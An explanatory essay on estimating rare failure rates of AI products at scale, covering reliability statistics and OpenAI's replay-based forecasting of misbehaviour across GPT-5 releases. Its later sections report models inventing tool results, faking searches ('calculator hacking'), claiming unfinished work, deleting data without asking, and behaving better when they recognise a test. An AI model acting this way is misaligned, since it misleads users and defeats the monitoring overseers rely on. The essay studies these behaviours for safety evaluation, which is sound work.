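Search engines and chat assistants are easier to test than flight computers. A failure rate of one in 7 million would be unacceptable for a flight computer that makes ten decisions a second, but it may be tolerable for many kinds of bad answer. Companies can also run millions of queries in parallel. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could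 show, since the limit depends on the system and the testing budget. They argued that as tests grow, more of the doubt is about whether the test setup and the method of judging answers can be trusted.

High volume removes much of this advantage if the goal is a small number of failures rather than a low rate. A product with 13.7 billion daily queries needs 41 billion test queries without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure a day. That is three days of traffic, and it would be three days at any volume. One person grading an answer a minute, day and night, would need about 78,000 years to check them all.

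### Evidence from design and from earlier versions

The usual reply is that engineers know more about a product than its test results show. Some complex systems do turn out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, but they ask whether anyone could have justified confidence in such reliability before years of use.

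A good record with earlier products gives only limited reassurance about the next one. If a team has released $n$ products and all of them met the required standard, then with a uniform prior the chance that the next one will meet it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five good releases that is six in seven, or 86%. The remaining one-in-seven chance of a bad release is a large doubt when the claim is about one query in 7 million. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

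Knowledge of the design can be stronger evidence, especially when a simple mechanism limits what a complicated one can do. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a safety system that stops a self-driving car, which may not need machine learning and so can be verified by conventional methods. Ordinary code that stops AI Overviews from appearing for certain queries could limit the model in a similar way. If engineers can show that the code always recognises those queries, they don't need to know how the model would have answered them, but they still need evidence about how it answers the queries that the code lets through.

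Engineers can also build confidence by improving a trusted product in small steps, provided they understand how each change affects the rest of the system and keep each version in use long enough to build a convincing record. Replacing a language model is usually neither a small change nor a well-understood one, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on any query, including ones the company didn't intend to affect.

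### When the model changes every few months

The old version's record counts for more when the company is surer that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose earlier software had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, the distance their example required with a strong prior. If the assessor is certain that the new software is no worse, the software needs no further testing to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

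The last figure is more than the old version originally needed. The assessor had a strong reason to trust the old software's design, but is only 80% confident about how the new software compares with it. More evidence on the old version can't remove that doubt.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which old tests also replace few new ones. The car's software stays the same but the driving moves from winter to summer, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work, but a new model seems likely to be a bigger change than a new season. Still, the paper criticises the common practice of either counting old evidence in full or discarding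 it, and its result gives that evidence a value somewhere in between.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using what a company knew about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. If the old version was bad, the new one may have improved just enough to pass the test while still failing too often. A test with no failures then rules out less than it would have for the old version.

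The belief that a new version of a language model is no worse than the old one is hard to support, because average quality can go up while a failure that affects one query in a million becomes ten times as common. Google presumably expected the change behind the "disregard" fault to be an improvement.

Some evidence applies even after the model changes. Code outside the model still blocks the same queries unless someone changes it. The company can also run the queries that caused past failures on the new model and see at once whether any of the old faults remain. But a model that passes all of this curated test set may have faults that no earlier model had.

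## How many failures to expect at billions of queries a day

If a product answers $N$ queries a day and a share $p$ of its answers are failures, it will produce an average of $Np$ failures a day. At 13.7 billion queries, a failure rate of one in a million means 13,700 failures a day.

If failures are independent of one another, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard description of how often a rare event happens when there are many chances for it. The probability of at least one failure is then

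$$1-e^{-Np}.$$

The table treats every Google search as if it received an AI answer.

| Failure rate | Google Search: expected failures a day | Google Search: chance of a failure in any given minute | ChatGPT, at 2.5 billion prompts: expected failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 137 million | Practically 100% | 25 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.7 million | Practically 100% | 2.5 million |
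| 1 in 10,000 | 1.37 million | Practically 100% | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 137,000 | Practically 100% | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13,700 | 99.99% | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,370 | 61% | 250 |
| 1 in 100 million | 137 | 9% | 25 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 14 | 1% | 2.5 |

Even if only one query in a billion fails, the chance that Google gets through a day without a failure is about one in 900,000. For that chance to be 50%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 20 billion.

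### Why failures come in bursts

The expected count $Np$ is correct even when failures are related to each other, but the Poisson formula assumes they are independent. A Poisson count with an average of 13,700 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{13{,}700}$, or about 117, so on 95% of days there would be roughly 13,470 to 13,930 failures. Real daily counts vary far more. A news event can make thousands of people type the same query within an hour, and a viral screenshot can do the same for a query that nobody used to type. A change to the product can also make a whole class of queries fail at once, as happened with "disregard".

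Suppose the average is still 13,700 failures a day, but they all come in bursts of 137,000, once every ten days on average. About 90% of days would then have no failures, and so would half of all weeks. A company that saw nothing wrong in the week after a launch could still have a product that fails 5 million times a year. If every burst contains $b$ failures, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{b}$ times the Poisson value, or 370 times in this example.

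Microsoft has recorded bursts of this kind in its crash reports. Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, describe the company's system for collecting reports from about a billion computers. In February 2007, malware called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart in a loop. Reports of the crash rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day, then fell below 100,000 a day within three days of a fix. One computer sent 27,000 reports. Microsoft built the system to handle at least 100 million reports a day so that it could survive such events. Even in an ordinary month, the daily total typically varied by around 10% from its average, whereas a Poisson count of a million a day would vary by about 0.1%.

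### Google's figure of one in 7 million

To turn Google's rate of policy violations, below one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview, into a daily count, one needs to know how many AI Overviews it shows. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found them on 13.7% of trending US queries, a percentage that matches the daily billions of searches only by coincidence. If the same share applies to all searches, and every query is unique, the statement allows up to

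$$\frac{13.7\times10^{9}\times 0.137}{7\times10^{6}} \approx 270$$

violations a day, or about 98,000 a year.

Only the 7 million comes from Google's statement. The search volume is a minimum that Google published in 2025, and the display rate comes from 2026 data on trending queries, which are not a random sample of what people type. If AI Overviews appeared on half of all searches, the limit would be about 980 a day. The calculation also assumes that the 2024 violation rate still holds, although Google has changed the product many times since.

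The assumption that every query is unique matters more than it may seem to. Imagine 7 million different queries that people type 14 million times in total, and suppose that exactly one of them produces a violation. If one person types that query, the violation rate among answers served is one in 14 million. If a screenshot spreads and 10,000 people type it, the rate is about one in 1,400. Google's figure would be the same in both cases. In general, if people type the average query $m$ times and the average violating query $m_v$ times, then

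$$\text{rate among answers served} = \text{rate among unique queries} \times \frac{m_v}{m}.$$

The limit of 270 therefore holds if violating queries are about as popular as others. Google said the odd answers of May 2024 were mostly on uncommon queries. If the same is true of violations, the real number would usually be below 270 but could jump far above it when one of those queries became popular.

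As worded, Google's figure also covers only the violations Google found. If its checks find half of all violations, the limit doubles to about 540. The figure leaves out answers that are wrong without being violations, so it can't be compared with press estimates of how many errors AI Overviews make in an hour.

### What is left after testing and repair

A company fixes many of the faults it finds, so the failures that users see come mostly from faults that the tests missed. Let a *fault* be the shared cause of one failure class, and let its rate $\lambda$ be the probability that the next live query triggers it and gets a bad answer. If the company tests $T$ random queries and fixes every fault that shows up, the chance that this one escapes is $(1-\lambda)^T$, which is very close to $e^{-\lambda T}$. An escaped fault goes on causing failures at rate $\lambda$, and a repaired one causes none,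 so its expected rate after the test is

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda T}.$$

The table shows what this means for a test of 1 million queries and a product with Google's volume.

| Rate of the fault | Failures a day before the test | Chance that the fault escapes | Expected failures a day after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 137,000 | 0.005% | 6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13,700 | 37% | 5,040 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,370 | 90% | 1,240 |
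| 1 in 100 million | 137 | 99% | 136 |

Common faults do little harm afterwards because the test almost always catches them. Very rare ones usually escape but affect few queries. The most damaging faults are those with a rate of exactly $1/T$, which is where the derivative of $\lambda e^{-\lambda T}$ is zero. Each fault can therefore contribute an expected failure rate of at most

$$\frac{1}{eT}.$$

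Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, derived a limit on the failure rate of ordinary software. If a product started with $K$ faults, its expected failure rate after $T$ test queries is at most $K/(eT)$ per query. After a million test queries, each original fault could still cause up to about 5,000 expected failures a day at Google's volume, and 1,000 faults could cause up to about 5 million. Lowering the limit for 1,000 faults to one failure a day would require about 5 trillion test queries, which is a year of Google's traffic.

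Only a rather bad product would reach this worst case. Each of the 1,000 faults would have to occur about once in a million queries, so the product would have failed 13.7 million times a day before any repairs, and the test would have found about 1,000 failures. If a company's graders found only 20, it could be sure its product was far below the limit, provided the graders had recognised the failures they saw.

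*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) lists the assumptions behind the limit. Fixing one fault must not change the failure rates of the others, the mix of inputs must stay the same, and the company must detect and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure. Language models can violate all three assumptions. Retraining a model to fix one fault can make others worse, a viral query can multiply a fault's failure rate overnight, and graders miss some failures.

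The same paper shows that the limit is usually too pessimistic for large programs. In several IBM products and versions of the Stratus operating system, the logarithms of the fault rates roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 2.6 to 3.5. The limit then becomes $K/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma T)$. At $\sigma = 3$, each fault can contribute at most about 1,800 failures a day in the example above, instead of 5,000. Bishop and Bloomfield attribute the pattern to branching, because reaching deeply nested code takes many decisions in a row, and multiplying many probabilities tends to produce this distribution. A language model's answers don't come from a tree of hand-written branches, so the explanation may not carry over, and the original limit is safer.

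### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The number of failures to expect depends heavily on how widely fault rates vary. In 1984 Ed Adams of IBM published an analysis of failure reports from nine of the company's most widely used software products. Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that few such data sets record how much people used the software. IBM had that information because it charged customers by machine use.

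Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce the figures. The table combines their eight groups of faults into four.

| Average time until a given fault affects a given user | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 or 5,000 years | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 or 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 or 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.58 or 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

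About a third of all faults were in the 5,000-year group, meaning that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of use. The proportions were nearly the same in all nine products. One user is very unlikely to see a fault from this group, but a million users would run into it about 200 times a year.

According to these data, IBM could prevent more than half of all failures by fixing the most common 1.4% of faults, and about 85% by fixing the most common 9%. To prevent the remaining 15%, it would have to find the other 91% of faults, each of which a typical user would encounter less than once a century.

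In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball calculate how quickly reliability improves with testing. The chance that any single fault survives falls exponentially with testing, but Adams found that the failure rate of a large system falls only in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tests. After $T$ tests, most of the remaining failures come from faults that each cause about one failure in $T$ tests. Large programs usually have many such faults because they contain faults of every degree of rarity. Ten times as much testing therefore makes the product about ten times as reliable, however long the company has already been testing.

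Brady and colleagues also saw in their own work as software developers that a team testing a program usually improves it quickly and then finds fewer and fewer bugs, but a new tester often finds important ones soon after taking over. The first team had tested only the inputs it was inclined to try. Similarly, when a curated test set no longer produces failures, other inputs may still cause them.

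Cobb and Mills calculated from Adams's figures that a fix from testing typical use lengthened the time between failures about 21 times as much as a fix from trying to cover every path through the program. Tests of every path are as likely to find a 5,000-year fault as a common one, and most faults are very rare. This result favors random samples of live traffic over curated tests, but only if all failures matter equally. A company might reasonably spend months looking for a one-in-a-billion fault that produces dangerous medical advice.

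Cobb and Mills also report that Adams traced most of the failures he studied to an earlier attempt to fix something else.

### Koopman's argument about heavy tails

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on self-driving car safety, argues that finding and fixing faults may hardly help. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and a company that tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles, the company will see each kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles, the company will see only 1% of them. After it fixes those, the car will meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

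The example works equally well with queries in place of miles.

| | 100 faults, each 1 in 100 million | 100,000 faults, each 1 in 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a test of 1 billion queries | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different faults found | 100 | About 995 |
| Faults seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Failures a day before repair, at Google's volume | 13,700 | 13,700 |
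| Failures a day after repair | Fewer than 1 | About 13,560 |

Before the repairs, a company that looked only at the failure rate could not tell these products apart. Testing would even seem to have been more productive for the one with 100,000 faults, since its engineers would have fixed nearly ten times as many.

Koopman leaves open whether the real world resembles the second column. *Software Risk and Autonomy* puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Its proposed remedy is a car that can recognise an unfamiliar situation and stay safe in it. The closest equivalent in search is to withhold the AI Overview when a query looks strange, which Google began to do more often after May 2024, but the system that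 answered the rocks query had not identified it as strange.

Running the same tests again doesn't help. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the "pesticide paradox", which holds that a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

### When repair works well

Microsoft's crash reports are the best evidence for the opposite view, that fixing a few common bugs could prevent most crashes despite a long tail of rare ones. The company sorts the reports into "buckets", each meant to hold the crashes from one bug. In tests of Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Word before the 2010 release of Office, fewer than 2% of the buckets held half of all the reports. The quarter of reports about the rarest crashes were spread across 88% to 93% of the buckets.

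Three weeks after 9,000 Microsoft employees began using the test version of Office, programmers had fixed bugs responsible for more than 22% of the reports. Another company, which made software that runs in the core of Windows, started using the reports in May 2007 and dealt with its 20 most common problems within a month. Within five months, its share of all such crashes had fallen from 7.6% to 3.8%.

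*Software reliability* describes a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. In repeated runs of a program on independent random inputs, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as errors were corrected, which means each correction removed a similar proportion of the remaining failures. If the faults had been as numerous and as similar in failure rate as in Koopman's pessimistic example, each correction would have removed almost no failures.

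The gains also shrank at Microsoft. The 500 largest buckets held 65% of the reports for Windows Vista but 58% after the first major update, because programmers had fixed many of the most common bugs and the remaining reports were spread more evenly. However, so many computers sent reports that even very rare bugs eventually appeared often enough to diagnose, including some that had been in Windows NT and Office for more than five years.

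Google has enough traffic to do the same. A fault that affects one query in 100 billion occurs about once a week in its traffic, so all 100,000 faults in Koopman's pessimistic example would probably show up within a few months. But while Windows can usually detect a crash and offer to report it, Google's system can't distinguish a false answer from a true one, so weekly failures don't make a fault easier to fix unless someone recognises them.

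### Data that would tell the cases apart

The Good–Turing method, which can estimate how incomplete a list of failure classes is, can also predict how well repair will work. Adding up over all faults, the expected number that appear exactly once in a random test is $\sum\lambda T e^{-\lambda T}$. This is exactly $T$ times $\sum\lambda e^{-\lambda T}$, the expected failure rate after perfect repair. If $F_1$ is the number of faults seen exactly once, then

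$$\text{failure rate after repair} \approx \frac{F_1}{T}.$$

If graders check 1 million queries and engineers fix every fault found, each fault that appeared exactly once still adds about 13,700 to the estimate of remaining daily failures at Google's volume. The repairs should work well if nearly every fault appeared many times, but most failures will continue if nearly every fault appeared only once.

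*STADS* (2018) recommends the same approach for ordinary software, using methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. It warns that the time since the last discovery is a very unreliable guide to how long the next one will take. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds formulas for predicting how many new kinds of behaviour a longer test would reveal, so a team can decide whether the extra testing is worth doing.

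*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) disputes that such estimates work, arguing that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability and that the results of automated testing aren't statistically independent. Randomly sampling live queries largely avoids the independence problem, but sorting failures by cause is probably harder for written answers than for crashes. For example, if graders put every false answer under "hallucination", no fault would appear only once, and the estimate would wrongly imply that fixing the faults found would remove nearly all failures.

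Microsoft had this difficulty even with crashes. Between 4% and 10% of the Office reports were alone in their buckets. If the software had sorted these reports correctly, a similar share of future crashes would come from bugs nobody had seen. Glerum and colleagues assumed that it had sorted all of them wrongly, because in their experience real bugs always turn up more than once. By their count, up to 37% of PowerPoint reports may have been in the wrong bucket.

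A company can avoid the sorting problem by measuring the failure rate again after repairs. Suppose graders find 100 failures among 10,000 random queries, and engineers fix every cause they can identify. The team then draws 10,000 new queries from the same period of traffic. If the repaired product fails on about 20 of them, a few faults caused most of the failures. If it fails on 95, the rest of the distribution is much like Koopman's second example, or the repairs didn't work. Reusing the original 10,000 queries would not distinguish these cases, since the product would probably pass on nearly all of them. Counting the repairs would not distinguish them either because, as Littlewood (1996) notes in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, engineers don't know how large a fault they have removed even when a fix succeeds.

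Google said in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one but works on updates that help broad sets of queries, including new ones. The public failures suggest that this can work, since unrelated questions about rocks and highlighters went wrong for the same reason. But people tend to share failures that others can easily reproduce, so the famous ones probably come from unusually large classes of failures. Google's explanation lists the improvements but doesn't give the failure rates on new queries before and after.

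## Replaying past conversations through a new model

Before release, a company can estimate how often a new model will fail by running it on messages that people have already sent to the old one. It can then check the estimate by measuring the same failures after release. OpenAI does both with a method called Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues test the method on conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series. OpenAI summarizes the work in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

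### How the method works

1. OpenAI draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details.
2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes the rest. The part it keeps is the *prefix*.
3. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
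5. Graders, which are language models with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, label the replies. The share that they flag is the forecast.
6. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on live conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a bread recipe, gets one, and then asks for the quantities in grams. If OpenAI samples the second message, the prefix includes the old model's recipe, and the new model writes only the answer about grams.

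If $P_{\text{old}}(h)$ is the probability of prefix $h$ in conversations with the old model, and $f_{\text{sim}}(h)$ is the chance that the new model's simulated reply is a failure, the forecast and the true rate are

$$\hat p = \sum_h P_{\text{old}}(h)\,f_{\text{sim}}(h), \qquad p = \sum_h P_{\text{new}}(h)\,f_{\text{live}}(h).$$

The forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product.

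Replay coverage depends on how many replies the company can afford to generate and check, rather than on what testers can imagine, as it does with curated tests. Replay can catch problems like Google's "disregard" fault, because people had searched for the word before and only the new version mishandled it. But if one search in a million were for any of the affected words, a replay of 200,000 searches would have had about a four in five chance of including none of them.

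A random sample also avoids selection bias. OpenAI's usual test for forbidden content, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models behaved badly, so its scores can't be read as failure rates. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the hate prompts in that set, but graders flagged only 38 in 100,000 of its live replies for hate.

Models can often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. A replayed conversation contains fewer signs of a test because a real user wrote the messages.

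### The trial

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and the team left out business accounts, temporary chats and anything with an attached file. The rates describe only this part of ChatGPT's traffic, and the rest may differ.

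The graders looked for 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are forms of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a tool or claiming to have finished a task it hadn't. No category covers honest mistakes, although OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model's replies. "Fabricated facts" applies only when the model's own reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. The rocks answer, in which a model accurately summarised a bad source, would probably not have counted.

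The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the live results.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all failures, the forecast and the measured live rate will both be half what they should be, and may agree perfectly. Conversely, if a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, a grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 100,000 will report about twice the true rate.

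### How accurate the forecasts were

The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000, and a method can get a high correlation over that range just by distinguishing common failures from rare ones.

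Replay usually predicted correctly whether a failure would become more or less common. In the categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, 13 live failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay got the direction right for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for 7. With smaller changes included, replay was right for 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts for 16.

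Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so they could not show a change. Excluding extremism, Replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Replay's correct predictions on extremism were also based on very little data. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 unsafe replies per 100,000, or two or three in a sample of 200,000.

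To compare the sizes of the errors, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the live result. If graders flag $K$ of $N$ live replies, a forecast rate $p$ scores

$$-\frac{K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N},$$

and lower is better. Challenging Prompts doesn't produce live rates, so the team converted its scores using a curve fitted to just three earlier models. Replay then had the better score in six of nine categories. If the two methods were equally good, each of the nine differences would be as likely to favour one as the other, which gives $2^9 = 512$ equally likely combinations. Only 24 of these would give replay an average advantage at least as large as the one observed, so $p = 24/512$, or 0.047.

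This result is fragile. The same test gave 0.135 with the March forecasts and 0.006 with the April forecasts. The team got the final figure by correcting a mistake in the baseline that they noticed only after seeing the live results, and they write in the paper that nobody should call it confirmatory.

The other preregistered comparison was with a forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. Replay did not beat this forecast ($p = 0.66$). It had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories, but its losses outweighed its gains. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the old rate hard to beat. Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

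Nobody knows before release which categories will change. For GPT-5.4, trusting replay whenever it forecast a big change would have worked only half the time. The table lists the eight categories where the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
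| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Replay |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Old rate |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Replay |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Replay |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |
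| Reasoning that mentions being in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Replay |

The forecast for tool results was impressive, since the live rate tripled and replay came within 5% of it. The forecast for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was the worst of the 20. Replay predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. If GPT-5.4 had answered all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, the forecast would have been 42,500 cases a day and the actual number 880,000.

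Calculator hacking is also the best example of what the audit can do. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running its audit on a simulation of that release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

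The team separated the two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Since the prefixes then came from the right traffic, any remaining difference from the live rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main reason was a difference between the software that generated the trial's replies and the software used in the live product. OpenAI has since removed this difference. Tools are a harder problem because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as web pages and files, which may have changed since. A search engine would have the same problem, because replaying last month's queries would return results from today's web.

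Coding agents are the extreme case, since one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had a judge model try to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated ones. At first the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

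Changes in what people write caused smaller errors in this trial. However, the models were closely related, and a big new feature could change the traffic much more. Replaying ordinary Google searches, for example, would have been a poor test for AI Mode, where people type much longer ones. For the typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The team concluded that it should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

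The simulation covers only one reply at a time. If a new model tends to lead people into trouble over a long conversation, the prefixes won't show it, because the old model wrote the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### What is too rare to see

OpenAI says that in these experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. A sample of that size has a detection limit of $0.7/200{,}000$, or about one in 290,000, which roughly agrees with OpenAI's figure.

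A failure rate of one in 200,000 means 5,000 failures per billion messages. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 2.5 billion prompts a day, that is 12,500 failures a day, and the volume is almost certainly higher now. The limit also applies to each kind of failure separately, so ten unrelated kinds, each just below it, could together cause nearly 125,000 failures a day.

Measuring how often a failure occurs takes more data than noticing that it exists. A behaviour that occurs once in 20,000 replies would appear about ten times in a sample of 200,000, and chance alone would often move that count by a third.

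Discovering a new kind of failure takes even more conversations. The team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's live traffic at a rate above about one in 35,000, and its audit of 700,000 conversations found none. The team assumed it would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the audit, so the threshold is much higher than the rule of three would give. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a behaviour just under this threshold would occur about 71,000 times a day.

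OpenAI also gives the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would be unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is just under 10%. A 50% chance would require about 7 million replies, or 140 million grading decisions if each of 20 categories had a separate grader. The paper suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. OpenAI still considers red-teaming and other targeted tests necessary for the rarest failures.

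### Replay with public data

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could stand in for them. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Replaying WildChat conversations also predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is significantly but not much better than chance.

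This result is surprisingly good for people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. An auditor could use it to tell common failures from rare ones, but it would be of little use for checking a claim that a rate had risen by half.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect misalignment. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. It is unclear how well WildChat would work for other companies' models, since all its conversations were with OpenAI's.

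### Use in later releases

OpenAI now includes these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It compared two simulations rather than comparing a simulation with live rates, which cancels some of the errors both simulations share. The threshold for calling a change significant was loose enough that one in ten unchanged categories would pass it by chance, and OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories it tested.

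When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment. But it did not check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. This is a loss, because checking old forecasts lets outsiders judge the method. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, liked the shift from challenging prompts to actual traffic but complained that many of the system card's measurements can't be compared with those in earlier cards.

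OpenAI did check one forecast in the card. Replaying employees' coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model.

For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour. They flagged neither model at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were a random sample, the rule of three would put the rate of such highest-level flags below about one in 18,000.

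### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, a larger test will not reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of runs in six groups of ordinary tests. Its explanations mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

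The model's reasoning shows a similar gap. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% and 76% of the runs in two groups of alignment tests. The team used separate runs of GPT-5.2 to assess this reasoning, and they classified it as often affecting the model's behaviour in the alignment tests. This suggests an effect, but the team did not rerun the tests without the clues to see whether the behaviour changed.

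A forecast can still be fairly accurate if the model recognises a few of the replayed conversations as tests. Suppose it recognises 5% of them, behaves perfectly in those, and otherwise acts as it would in real use. If the recognised conversations are no riskier than the others, the true failure rate is only about 5% higher than the forecast. The error could be much larger if the model tends to recognise tests in the situations where it would otherwise misbehave.

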